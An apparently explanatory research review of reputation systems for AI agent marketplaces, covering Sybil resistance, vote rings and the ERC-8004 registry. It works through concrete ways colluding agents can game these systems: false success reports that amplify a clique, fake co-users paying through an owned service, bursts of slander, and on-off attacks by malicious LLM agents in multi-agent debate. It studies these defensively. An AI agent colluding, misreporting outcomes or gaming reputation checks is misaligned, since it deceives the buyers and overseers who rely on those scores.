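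Scoring by hitting time stops an agent from gaining when endorsements loop back to it, but members of a ring can still pass reputation to one another. Once the walker reaches the first of the five finance agents, which endorse one another in a loop, its chances of reaching each of the five before the next restart are 1, 0.85, 0.72, 0.61 and 0.52. These add up to 3.71, compared with 6.67 under ordinary propagation, and the sum approaches 6.67 as the ring grows. The loop therefore doesn't help a colluder push one agent to the top, but it still helps considerably if the colluder wants many agents that look respectable. Any rule that lets an honest agent vouch for strangers also lets a dishonest agent with the same score vouch for them just as effectively.

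Traupman's algorithm, RAW, blocks loops more directly by preventing the walker from visiting the same agent twice between restarts. An attacker can still send the walker to dead ends, which cuts the time it spends with competitors. Traupman proves that this can raise the attacker's expected score by a factor of at most about 2.6 at α = 0.85. RAW also lets each buyer choose the starting agents, so the buyer can leave out the agent it is checking and that agent's close partners.

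Both methods take more computation than propagation because they rely on simulated walks. The formula in Hopcroft and Sheldon's paper requires about 71,000 steps per agent to get within 10% with 99% confidence, on top of an ordinary PageRank calculation. For the 170,000 agents registered under ERC-8004, that is 12 billion steps. A central operator could easily run them, but an agent could hardly justify repeating the process from its own starting point for a one-cent purchase.

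MeritRank, which Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse proposed in 2022, is designed to limit how much fake identities gain, not to eliminate the gain. Its *transitivity decay* makes reputation fade with distance from the starting point. Its *connectivity decay* lowers the scores of agents that depend on a single link to the rest of the graph. This affects a cluster of fakes behind one attack edge, but also an honest newcomer with only one sponsor. Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that no reputation system can be widely applicable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant at the same time.

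### Disposable identities

Protecting the ranking of an attacker's main identity doesn't help much if the attacker can profit from disposable ones. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, examine systems in which an agent's score rises when it works for others and falls when others work for it. They prove that such a mechanism cannot be Sybil-proof if it meets four conditions:

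- Agents with no recorded work do not affect anyone else's score.
- Agents' names do not matter.
- One good report from a known agent can lift a stranger above the default score.
- No agent can gain by misreporting work.

The proof substitutes a fake identity for a real agent. Suppose a buyer knows agent J, and J reports that a stranger, K, has done useful work. K's score goes up. J now creates a fake identity and files the same report about it. The buyer can't tell the fake from K, so the fake's score goes up too, and the fake can claim free work. When its score runs out, J can create another, and can keep doing this forever without doing any work in return.

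The obvious fix is to require more reports. Seuken and Parkes describe a wrapper that removes each possible set of up to *K* agents from the record in turn, recalculates the score each time and keeps the lowest result. If an attacker has at most *K* fake identities, one of these calculations leaves them all out, so the attacker can no longer get unlimited work without doing any in return. It may still profit by doing some work.

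This fix has two drawbacks. An honest agent that only *K* others can vouch for drops back to the default score. If agents meet at random, the chance of having *K* reports about an agent falls exponentially as *K* rises. The amount of calculation also grows quickly. In a market of 50 agents, protecting against five fakes takes about 2.4 million recalculations.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a market where agents sell services, because making a sale doesn't lower a seller's score. Seuken and Parkes separate accounting from reputation for a similar reason. But the substitution works there too. If a trusted agent's recommendation can win a first customer for an unknown specialist, it can also win one for a fake, which can take the money, deliver nothing and disappear.

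### One bogus vote per attack edge

Under propagation, the reputation that crosses one attack edge can raise the scores of many fake identities. A *maximum-flow* rule prevents this by limiting the capacity of every link. The flow between two points cannot exceed the smallest total capacity of any set of links that separates them. Fake identities can add any number of links among themselves, but anything they send to the honest side still has to cross the attack edges.

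Tran and colleagues' SumUp system uses this principle to count votes on online content. A trusted *vote collector* gathers votes along paths through a graph of trust links between users, such as friendships. Each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link it crosses. If every link has a capacity of 1, an attacker with ten attack edges can deliver at most ten votes, however many identities it runs.

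This also blocks honest votes. A collector with two links could receive only two votes, and at least half the users in the YouTube test graph had no more than two links. Raising every capacity would also let in more bogus votes.

SumUp therefore raises capacity only near the collector, by handing out *tickets*. Suppose the collector has six tickets and gives three to each of its two neighbours. Each neighbour keeps one and passes one to each of two users farther out, who keep theirs. The collector's own links each have a capacity of 3, so together they can carry six votes. Farther out, a link's capacity is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one. The next four links therefore each have a capacity of 2, and every link beyond them, which no tickets reached, has a capacity of 1.

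The ticket holders form the *vote envelope*, and everyone else's votes enter through it. An attack edge outside the envelope can carry only one vote. SumUp keeps the envelope small by starting with 100 tickets and doubling that number only while the votes collected exceed half the tickets.

Tran and colleagues show that the chance of any attack edge falling inside the envelope is less than the number of attack edges times the number of tickets, divided by the number of users. With 100 attack edges and 400 tickets in a graph of 446,000 users, this bound is about 9%. The calculation assumes that attack edges are placed at random, but an attacker who knows the collector's identity has a strong incentive to befriend the collector's neighbours.

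SumUp was tested on a synthetic network and on copies of two real social networks, one from YouTube with 446,000 users and one from Flickr with 1.53 million. Each network had ten adversaries, each with links from ten random honest users. On average, SumUp accepted about one bogus vote for each of these links, called attack edges, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. SybilLimit, an earlier defence that decides which users to admit and then counts all their votes, accepted about 30 per attack edge on the YouTube graph. SumUp also collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. It took about 5 milliseconds to collect 1,000 votes on the YouTube graph, while an exact maximum-flow algorithm took 50 seconds.

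They tested SumUp on real votes from Digg, a site where users voted news articles onto the front page. They gathered the votes on 6.5 million articles from 2004 to 2008, of which Digg had marked 137,480 as popular, and used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the vote collector. SumUp normally collects most honest votes, so they treated a popular article as suspicious if SumUp collected less than half of its votes. About 800 articles fell below this threshold.

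The researchers inspected a random sample of 30 articles and found signs of an attack on half of them and no obvious attack on the rest. For ten, more than 30% of the votes came from accounts registered on the day the article appeared. Nobody knew which Digg users were cheating, so the test can't give an error rate. As further evidence, the researchers found that articles with a smaller share of collected votes later received more "buries", Digg's negative votes.

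### Charging the whole path for a bad vote

The limit of one bogus vote per attack edge applies separately to each item. With 100 attack edges, an attacker can cast 100 bogus votes on every article, for a total of 100,000 across a thousand articles, without losing any capacity. SumUp can stop this only if someone reports that a vote was bad.

When the collector gives a voter negative feedback, SumUp adds a penalty to every link on the path to that voter. Penalising only the voter would be pointless, because the voter may be a fake identity that the attacker can replace at once. The path to a fake voter always crosses an attack edge, however many fakes the attacker creates. The penalty for each bad vote is 1 divided by the link's capacity, so a high-capacity link near the collector gets a smaller penalty per vote than a low-capacity link farther out.

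Penalties affect capacity in two ways. When a user divides tickets among its outgoing links, each point of penalty cuts a link's weight to a fifth. Once the penalty exceeds five, SumUp removes the link. A link with a capacity of 1 is therefore removed after its sixth bad vote.

Tran and colleagues tested this in a case where one of the collector's four links was itself an attack edge. On the first item, which had 400 honest voters, the attacker cast 800 bogus votes. After one round of feedback, the attacker could cast only 97. SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges after 12 rounds and all of them after another ten. It collected more than 80% of honest votes throughout the test.

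Some of the penalised links belong to honest users. An honest user who accepts one bad contact may lose the link that carries their votes to the collector, and so may others who depend on that link. Where possible, SumUp leaves each user up to three incoming links, so most users have another route. A user with only one link does not, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that some honest users may be left unable to vote. SumUp slowly restores removed links, including those of attackers.

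A mistaken report penalises every link on the path to an innocent voter, as heavily as a correct report would. SumUp reduces this risk by accepting feedback only from the collector and applying it only to that collector's own copy of the network. It also ignores positive feedback, so attackers cannot cancel their penalties by voting honestly on items they don't care about. The researchers could not test any of this on Digg because the site did not disclose who had cast each bury.

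### Putting a price on fake paths

SumUp depends on trust links being hard to get. This is roughly true of friendships, but a software agent can create a link by making a one-cent payment. Ramji and colleagues therefore measure links in dollars. Their system, Anduin, uses the x402 payments from the first section, 66.1 million payments totaling $6.1 million over 157 days on 16 blockchains.

To rate an unfamiliar provider, Anduin looks for paths that start with the buyer's own payments. Suppose the buyer has paid a data service, and another customer of that service, called a *co-user*, has also paid the unfamiliar provider. The co-user then connects the buyer to that provider, and the amounts paid along the path determine how much the connection counts.

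The three algorithms in Anduin differ in how they combine co-users. Say the buyer has paid the data service $4. One co-user has paid $8 each to the service and the new provider, and another has paid $1 to each.

- *Maximum flow* gives the provider a rating of 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4.
- *Summation* treats each co-user separately. The first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1, for a rating of 5.
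- *Amplified flow* multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users and lets them share the result. The two could use 9 but have only 8 available, so the rating is 8.

For all three, Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating cannot exceed what the attacker has paid to providers the buyer already uses. Payments between the attacker's own accounts don't help, because each path must include a payment to one of those honest providers, which the attacker does not get back.

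The algorithms were tested on a 90-day snapshot ending in June 2026. The test covered 813 buyers who, in the following 30 days, paid a provider that was new to them. Accuracy was how often each algorithm ranked that provider first, out of an average of 381 candidates. Attack cost was the least a simulated attacker had to spend to get a newly added provider of its own to a given rank, using as many fake buyers as it wanted.

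| Rule | Ranked the buyer's actual choice first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

*Collaborative filtering* here means counting how many co-users have paid the new provider, however small their payments. It is about as accurate as amplified flow, but amplified flow costs an attacker 23 times as much to beat. The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total, so the $8,259 is 20% of their spending. Maximum flow ranks badly because it often gives several providers the same top rating, as it did for 78% of buyers.

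The 20% figure is for reaching first place with every buyer. Reaching the top 25 costs 1.3% of the buyers' spend, or about 68 cents per buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach first place on its list for $291. The attacker also receives the services it buys from the honest providers, so it loses less if it can use or resell them.

One of the proof's two assumptions is that no honest co-user has ever paid the attacker's provider, on the ground that such a payment would reflect genuine service. This leaves out attack edges and the moles who earn them, so an attacker who does some good work can get a higher rating than the theorem allows.

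It also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a service that the attacker secretly owns. A fake co-user can pay $4 to that service and $4 to the attacker's new provider, and the attacker gets both payments back. Under summation, each co-user adds 4 to the new provider's rating and costs the attacker two network fees, 3.4 cents in total. A thousand of them add 4,000 for $34. Amplified flow has the same weakness. Maximum flow limits the gain to the $4 that the buyer originally paid, but it is the least accurate of the three.

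### Newcomers and the choice of starting point

A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings from Anduin, and a new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. The test understates this problem because it covers only the 813 buyers, out of 136,646 in the snapshot, who later tried a new provider, and only providers with at least two customers. Even so, for 9% of the 813 buyers, the list of candidates did not include the provider they chose. With only 15 days of payment history, the figure was almost 30%.

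The Digg data show the same difficulty for voters. Only 16% of users belonged to the well-connected core of the network, and most of the others had no followers. Most of the suspicious articles stood out because an unusually large share of their votes came from outside the core. Many of those voters may have been fake, but an honest new user would have looked the same.

A system can reserve some business for newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues give peers with a score of zero a 10% chance of being chosen for a download. They acknowledge that an attacker can fill this group with thousands of fake identities, each of which cheats once and disappears. Honest newcomers would then almost never be chosen. They suggest making each new user solve a puzzle that a computer cannot solve, but in a market of software agents this would also keep out honest agents.

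Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of approved providers. Whoever compiles the list therefore chooses which providers each new buyer trusts first. If a colluder gets one of its own services onto the list, every new buyer who pays that service gives the colluder the cheap path described above.

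## What do simulated attacks on agent reputation systems show?

In simulations, reputation systems for agents hold up well against colluders who are few, do bad work and follow a fixed script. Hardly any tests include a ring that serves outsiders well or reports false successes. TrustFlow's result for a vote ring also comes from a measure that can improve when the ring succeeds.

### When a successful ring improves the result

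Seliuchenko tested four attacks on a simulated market of 50 agents in eight fields, including medicine and finance. The market had 682 endorsement edges, 612 of them blind. He ran ten search queries and measured *precision at five*, the share of the top five results whose field matches the query.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Precision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | – |
| Vote ring | Five finance agents formed a loop of 75 heavily weighted endorsements | 80% | +2 |
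| Same-field Sybil pair | Two medicine agents exchanged 40 endorsements and spammed four medicine agents with calls | 74% | −4 |
| Cross-field Sybil pair | Two finance agents exchanged 30 heavy endorsements and called five well-connected agents 82 times | 78% | 0 |
| Laundering | A malicious agent endorsed a clean intermediary, which endorsed a well-connected agent | 78% | 0 |

Ten queries with five results each make only 50 slots, so a difference of 2 percentage points is one slot. With the vote ring in place, 40 slots held an agent from the right field, up from 39.

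We can learn little about the ring from this change in precision, because a finance agent counts as a correct answer to a finance query even if it cheats. Suppose a finance query returns four honest finance agents and one lawyer. If the ring pushes all five of its members to the top, precision on that query rises from 80% to 100%, even though every customer gets an invented balance sheet. If ring members replace only honest finance agents, precision doesn't change. A ring whose combined reputation grew by the full factor of 6.67 could therefore produce the same +2 change in precision as a harmless one.

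The −4 for the medicine pair is no more informative. Precision falls only when an agent from the wrong field takes a slot, so the figure leaves out whatever the pair gained on medicine queries, where it would expect to find its customers. (Seliuchenko reports that flagging the pair reverses its gains.)

The two zeros follow partly from how Seliuchenko set up the attacks. The finance pair's 82 calls gave reputation away to the agents they called, and the laundering chain never led back to the agent that started it. Ordinary PageRank would also have given the attackers nothing for these calls. TrustFlow's topic filter applies to the *caller's* reputation, and a finance agent's reputation aligns well with a finance call. Seliuchenko nevertheless credits the filter, arguing that a finance call aligns poorly with a medical agent's reputation.

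A better test would measure how many of the 50 slots the attackers fill, how far their ranks move, or what share of the traffic they would receive. Seliuchenko does give ranks for two malicious agents, which made 148 outgoing calls and finished 39th and 42nd out of 50. Those ranks are low, but they would still be a gain if the pair had started at 49th and 50th.

### Fake calls with honest outcomes

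*Internet 3.0* does measure what the attackers receive. Its ranking algorithm, AgentRank-UC, runs propagation twice, once using only the number of calls and once weighting the calls by how well they went, based on the caller's report of successes, quality, delay, cost and risk. The final score is a weighted geometric mean of the two, so a popular but incompetent agent scores lower than it would on popularity alone.

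Krishnamachari and Rajesh simulated a clique of 5 to 10 agents that mostly called one another. Its members succeeded about half the time, while strong all-round agents succeeded about 80% of the time. The simulation lasted 36 rounds, and after the first five, the rankings also influenced which agents got called. The table gives the range across three task types at the end of the run.

| Ranking based on | Clique's share of all reputation | Average competence of the top ten outside the clique |
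|---|---|---|
| Calls only | 14–17% | 0.77–0.83 |
| Calls and outcomes combined | 11–12% | 0.81–0.85 |
| Outcomes only | 8–9% | 0.82–0.86 |
| Plain success rate | 6–7% | 0.87–0.88 |

Compared with counting calls alone, the combined score reduced the clique's share by about a quarter and stopped it from growing over time. But the clique received even less when the ranking did not count calls separately, so in this simulation the usage half of the score only helped the colluders. Krishnamachari and Rajesh argue that usage is still worth including because outcome reports in a real market will be sparse and noisy.

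All of these results depend on honest reports. The simulation draws each outcome from the agent's true competence, so a clique member records a failure when its partner fails, whereas a real colluder would report a success. The theorem that limits the clique's combined score also assumes that collusion leaves the competence ranking unchanged.

The formula shows how much that lie could help. If success rate is the only factor and its coefficient is 1, AgentRank-UC weights each call by −ln(1 − success rate). Suppose a clique member makes 90 calls to its partners, with a 50% success rate, and 10 calls to strong outsiders, with an 80% success rate. The last column of the next table applies the earlier formula for a ring that keeps only part of its endorsements inside, with a damping factor of 0.85.

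| Weighting of the member's calls | Share kept in the clique | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls only | 90% | 4.26 |
| True success rates | 79% | 3.08 |
| Partners falsely reported at 99% | 96% | 5.50 |

Honest outcome reports weaken the clique, but dishonest ones make it stronger than if the system had counted calls and ignored outcomes.

Krishnamachari and Rajesh call strategic misreporting the most serious threat to their reporting scheme. They propose signed reports, optional confirmation from the agent that received the calls, and random audits of 1–5% of the calling relationships in each period. A signature proves who filed a report, but not that the report is true. If the caller and receiver collude, the receiver can confirm a false report, and an audit that compares their records will find that they match. An audit can also require proof from secure hardware,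 which is harder to fake, but none of the experiments tests this.

### Pooled ratings that fade

The alternative to propagation is to pool ratings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that does this. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating between 0 and 1.

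Cairn keeps two tallies for each agent, good evidence *G* and bad evidence *B*, which both start at 1. A rating *s* with weight *w* adds *ws* to *G* and *w*(1 − *s*) to *B*. The weight is normally 1, or 0.5 if the rater inspected something without using it. Both tallies shrink back towards 1 over time, and half of the added evidence is gone after three days. The score is

c · G/(G + B) + (1 − c) · ½, where c = n/(n + k)

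Here *n* = *G* + *B* − 2 is the amount of evidence that remains, and *k* is a constant, normally 3. Cairn publishes *c*, which measures confidence, with the score, so a buyer can tell an unknown agent (0.5 with zero confidence) from one with a long mediocre record. When there is little evidence, the formula pulls the score towards 0.5, so a single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only to 0.46.

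This is called a *time-decayed Beta score*, after the probability distribution that the two tallies define. The table shows what happens to an agent that receives ten identical ratings at once and then none.

| Days since the ratings | Score after ten perfect ratings | Score after ten zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Decay makes it harder for an agent to exploit an old good record, but a cheat's bad ratings fade just as fast. An agent that starts to cheat right after its ten perfect ratings can fail ten customers before its score falls below 0.5, assuming every customer it fails files a zero. If it waits six days, the third failure takes its score below 0.5.

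Chard and colleagues tested the score in simulations where agents repeatedly chose a peer, gave it a job and rated the result. The simulations used six scripted behaviours.

| Behaviour | Quality of work | Ratings it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always correct | Truthful |
| Faulty | Correct with a fixed probability | Truthful |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | 0 for everyone |
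| Colluder | Correct only for its partners | 1 for partners, 0 for everyone else |
| Camouflaged | Correct at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

Each test used 100 random seeds, with *k* set to 5. The final scores of faulty agents differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average. A score of 0.7 therefore meant that the agent succeeded about 70% of the time, which is more useful to a buyer than a ranking alone.

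### A majority of the ratings

Cairn detected colluders as long as they were a minority of the agents. When slanderers were a minority, it misjudged almost no honest agents. Cairn failed abruptly as either group approached half of the population, and with slanderers near half, it misjudged almost every honest agent.

This threshold follows from the formula, which gives a score above 0.5 exactly when *G* is larger than *B*. Pulling an uncertain score towards 0.5 never moves it to the other side, and decay shrinks the good and bad evidence by the same proportion. Both features limit the effect of a single rating, but neither protects an agent when most of its ratings are false.

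The failure is sharp because random variation averages out over many ratings. Suppose that 40% of raters slander everyone, the rest are truthful, and each rating comes from a randomly chosen rater. An honest agent with 20 ratings then has a 13% chance of receiving more false ratings than true ones. With 100 ratings, the chance falls to 2%. But if 60% of raters are slanderers, an honest agent with 100 ratings has a 97% chance of scoring below 0.5. Collecting more ratings therefore makes a wrong score more likely when most raters are slanderers.

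To exploit this, attackers only need to supply most of the recent evidence about one agent, even if they make up less than half of the population. Older ratings fade, so an agent that gets one honest rating a day has only about 4.3 ratings' worth of evidence at any time. Five false zeros filed together would push its score below 0.5. Cairn's formula doesn't depend on who filed a rating, so all five could come from the same rater unless another rule prevents it.

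Praise works the same way. In the collusion test, agents picked their peers at random, so a small clique received most of its ratings from honest outsiders. But in a real market, five colluding finance agents can call one another as often as they like. If outsiders file three bad ratings against one of them, its partners need only four good ratings to bring its score back above 0.5.

### No calls, no evidence

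A reputation system learns about an agent only when somebody uses that agent. Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a peer and measured how well Cairn then identified persistent liars. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are correct) with recall (the share of liars that are caught) and equals 1 for a perfect result.

| How agents choose a peer | F1 |
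|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to its score | 0.94 |
| Only if its score is at least 0.5 and its confidence at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

Cairn's F1 of 0.07 is very low. If every accusation was correct, Cairn caught fewer than 4% of the liars. A strict filter stops low-rated agents from getting more jobs, so nobody files the ratings that would expose them.

This does not mean that the liars did more damage. A new agent that fails its first job drops to a score of 0.47 with a confidence of 0.17 and no longer passes the filter. This protects customers from liars, but it also excludes an honest agent with one false rating, which can't recover its score if it gets no more jobs. Random choice separates honest agents from liars perfectly, but it keeps sending customers to known liars. Choosing in proportion to the score loses little accuracy and sends bad agents fewer jobs,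 so it looks like the best of the three.

The camouflaged agents worked honestly for a while and then gave only wrong answers. Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period, and the rest when the simulation ran longer. A detected agent received few jobs, and as its bad ratings faded, its score drifted back towards 0.5. Customers then tried it again, it gave them wrong answers, and Cairn detected it again. With a three-day half-life for ratings, this cycle can repeat indefinitely, and each time at least one customer buys a bad result.

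Warnings can also be hard to find once filed. Chard and colleagues took 894 recorded tasks from Cairn's live database of 218 tools and data sources and searched for each one. The tool that an agent had used appeared in the top five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, because reports of failure resemble a description of the task less closely than reports of success. An agent that finds no warning about a tool therefore shouldn't conclude that the tool is safe.

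### Three attackers out of ten

Colluders with less than half of the votes can do a lot of harm when honest agents disagree. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in *multi-agent debate*, where several agents answer the same question and a rule combines their answers into one. A reputation system can give more weight to agents that did well on earlier questions.

In each run, three of ten agents were malicious. Some attacks had them coordinate on a wrong answer. In the *on-off* attack, they answered honestly for 30 tasks to build a reputation and then attacked on every later task. In an adaptive version, they also waited for 30 tasks, but then only some of them attacked at a time. Other attacks involved a small change to a correct answer, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. To compare the combining rules alone, the researchers left out the debate rounds, in which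 agents would have read and revised one another's answers.

The experiments combined seven attacks with four mixes of language models and four choices of which agents were malicious, giving 112 conditions on each set of 100 tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct results on MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval Pro (programming tasks).

| Combining rule | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | HumanEval Pro, no attack | HumanEval Pro, attacked |
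|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 |
| Beta score | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 |
| EigenTrust | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

Majority voting did badly even though the attackers never had a majority. In the worst case, which combined the on-off attack with three malicious agents running on highly ranked models, it fell from 83% to 45% on the programming tasks. In 45 of the 70 attacked tasks, its output matched an answer the attackers had planted. This is probably because the three attackers voted as a bloc, while the seven honest agents could each write a different program. In the same test, the Beta score fell only from 79% to 75%, and EigenTrust from 79% to 78%.

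MiniRep rose from 79% to 81%. Before counting an answer, it uses a small language model to estimate whether the answer is correct, so a good record doesn't protect an agent that suddenly submits a bad one. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Across eight on-off and adaptive conditions on the programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best competing rule in five by 1 to 3 points (one to three tasks), tied in two and lost in one.

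MiniRep's lead on MATH comes more from picking better answers in general than from resisting attacks, since it lost 4.8 points under attack while the Beta score lost 0.9. Its detector flagged only about a third of the malicious answers on MATH and a tenth on the programming tasks, so most of the protection came from giving poor answers less weight.

Zhang and colleagues test how a group can misuse a reputation, but not how a vote ring can fake one. In every system that kept a record of past performance, the same language model provided the feedback by judging the answers after each task, so the attackers could not rate one another. MiniRep also benefits from having ten answers to the same question, whereas a customer that buys one balance sheet from one finance agent has nothing to compare it with.

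### A threshold or a multiplier

Pooled ratings and propagation respond differently as a group of colluders grows. The middle column of the next table gives the chance that slander in Cairn pushes an honest agent's score below 0.5 when the agent has 100 ratings. The last column gives the share of all reputation that a closed ring holds under propagation, if every agent has the same base trust and no honest agent endorses the ring.

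| Colluders' share of the market | Pooled ratings: honest agent scores below 0.5 | Propagation: ring's share of reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 2% | 40% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 60% | 97% | 60% |

The two columns measure different kinds of harm, but they show how harm changes with group size under each method. With pooling, a group below a threshold size achieves almost nothing, while a slightly larger one controls the result. Propagation has no such threshold, even at half of the population. A ring gains as soon as it closes a loop, and attack edges add to the gain, but the gain stays within a fixed multiple of what the ring receives from outside.

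The better choice depends on what the attacker can easily obtain. If new identities are easy to create and each can file a rating, one person can form a majority in a pooled system. Propagation can make those identities useless by giving them no base trust. If identities are hard to get but customers' endorsements are easy to earn, pooling has the advantage, because a few colluders cannot amplify the endorsements they receive. Pooling also accounts for bad reports, since a rating of zero lowers the score, whereas basic propagation has no way to record a complaint.

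### What the scripts leave out

In Cairn's simulation, colluders always fail outsiders, so every honest customer gives them a zero. The clique in *Internet 3.0* gives everybody mediocre service. Neither simulation includes moles, which are colluders who serve outsiders well. Moles did more damage than other colluders in the EigenTrust simulations.

Cairn's simulation also assumes that honest raters always know whether the work was correct, which is unrealistic when a program has just bought, for example, a legal opinion. If honest raters mistook good work for bad 20% of the time, an honest agent's average rating would fall below 0.5 once slanderers made up more than 37.5% of the raters, rather than more than 50%.

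None of the simulated attackers develops its own strategy. The adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, using MiniRep's current records to choose which malicious agents should act. But even this attack uses a group of fixed size, and the system has data on which agents run on the same model. An attacker in an open market could register more identities when its share of the ratings was too small, or stop cheating until its bad record counted for less.

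Chard and colleagues also tested their rating method on real agents by having a language model judge three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' average ratings had almost no correlation with their "karma", the site's popularity score (r = 0.02). A second language model re-rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (r = 0.85). This suggests that popularity on the site is a poor guide to quality, at least as language models judge it. But the researchers chose all the judges, so a vote ring could not have submitted ratings.

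## How common is collusion in deployed agent registries?

Most reviewers on the ERC-8004 agent registry look coordinated. Xiong and colleagues collected ratings up to 13 May 2026 and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Their automated flag has no known error rate, and an honest company that rates agents in bulk could trigger it. There is less evidence from other agent platforms, but on one marketplace faked download counts pushed malware up the rankings.

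### The price of a rating

To rate an agent under ERC-8004, a wallet sends the registry the agent's number, a score, and up to two tags for what the score measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can add a link to evidence, such as a payment record, but the registry doesn't require or check it. The registry bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner needs only a second wallet with a few cents for network fees to get round this.

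The median fee for one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. On each chain, a single top rating could lift the median rated agent above 90, which Xiong and colleagues use as an example trust threshold. Rated agents have few other ratings to dilute a fake one, with an average of 2.0 on Ethereum and 4.3 on Base.

One rating can also destroy an agent's reputation, because the registry accepts scores as low as −10³⁸. If an agent has ten ratings that average 95, a single score of −950 brings its average to zero. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero too. Hardly anyone seems to have tried this. Xiong and colleagues found only 20 negative scores on Base, and 730 of the 764 scores above 100 were revenue figures for agents.

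Both attacks target the plain average of all ratings. A buyer can ignore scores outside the range from 0 to 100, or count only reviewers it trusts. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the systems that are meant to rate reviewers under the standard do not exist yet. One service, Helixa, computes its own score instead of using the average, but this helps only buyers who use Helixa.

### What remains without the flagged reviewers

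| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentage of reviewers flagged is a poor guide to the damage. BNB Smart Chain has the lowest percentage, but its flagged reviewers, about 45 people or programs, wrote nearly all of its ratings. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the ratings, so most rated agents still have some feedback when those ratings are removed.

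The paper's main text and appendix give different results for the same calculation. For example, the share of Base agents left with no ratings is 89.4% in the main text and 86.8% in the appendix. The abstract and the table above use the appendix figures.

The registry has also grown since May. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 418,959 ratings on Base on 3 August, more than three times as many. (They counted only 11,705 on BNB Smart Chain, far fewer than the May total. ERC-8004 never deletes a rating, so the two studies must be counting differently.)

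In a separate check that doesn't depend on the flag, Xiong and colleagues looked for Base reviewers who had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, to any recipient. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings, so about 95% of the ratings came from accounts with no sign of having bought anything through x402. This is strong evidence that the ratings are not customer reviews, but it isn't evidence of collusion, since a program that checks whether agents are online doesn't need to pay them.

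### A shared source of money

The flag is based on who first funded each reviewer's wallet. A new wallet needs some cryptocurrency to pay network fees, and the blockchain shows which address sent it. If the same address first funded two reviewers, Xiong and colleagues put them in the same group. If one reviewer funded another, both belong to the group of whoever funded the first. The rule also applies across chains, so an address that funds one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base links the two. The rule ignores funds sent by a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain.

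Grouping wallets by shared funding catches a finance agent's owner who creates ten wallets and funds them all from one account. It could also group strangers who withdrew their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Platforms that set up wallets for their customers' agents create the same pattern when they fund all the wallets from one treasury. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses shared funding to group wallets but does not conclude that one party controls them.

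Xiong and colleagues do not describe any step to remove exchange wallets, nor do they report any test on reviewers whose owners are known. Their methods section calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, but their abstract omits that word and refers to "coordinated Sybil behavior". *AgentValve* (2026) keeps "candidate" when it cites the result.

They did check how the groups behaved, and describe one case from each chain:

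- On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 89% of these were scores of 100.
- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day. That is 74% of all ratings on the chain. Most of the scores were 70.
- On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. At the median fee, all 800 ratings would have cost $2.16.

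The case on Base is the hardest to explain innocently, because an honest reviewer has no reason to abandon a wallet after giving ten perfect scores. But the flag's rule excludes these wallets because their operator funded them through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing the contract's transactions back to the operator. So the flag can miss real campaigns as well as catch innocent reviewers.

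### An honest bulk rater

Suppose a monitoring company checks whether 1,000 agents are online. It divides the work among 20 wallets, funds them all from one account, and posts a score of 1 ("reachable") for each agent that responds. The flag would apply to all 20 wallets because they share a funder.

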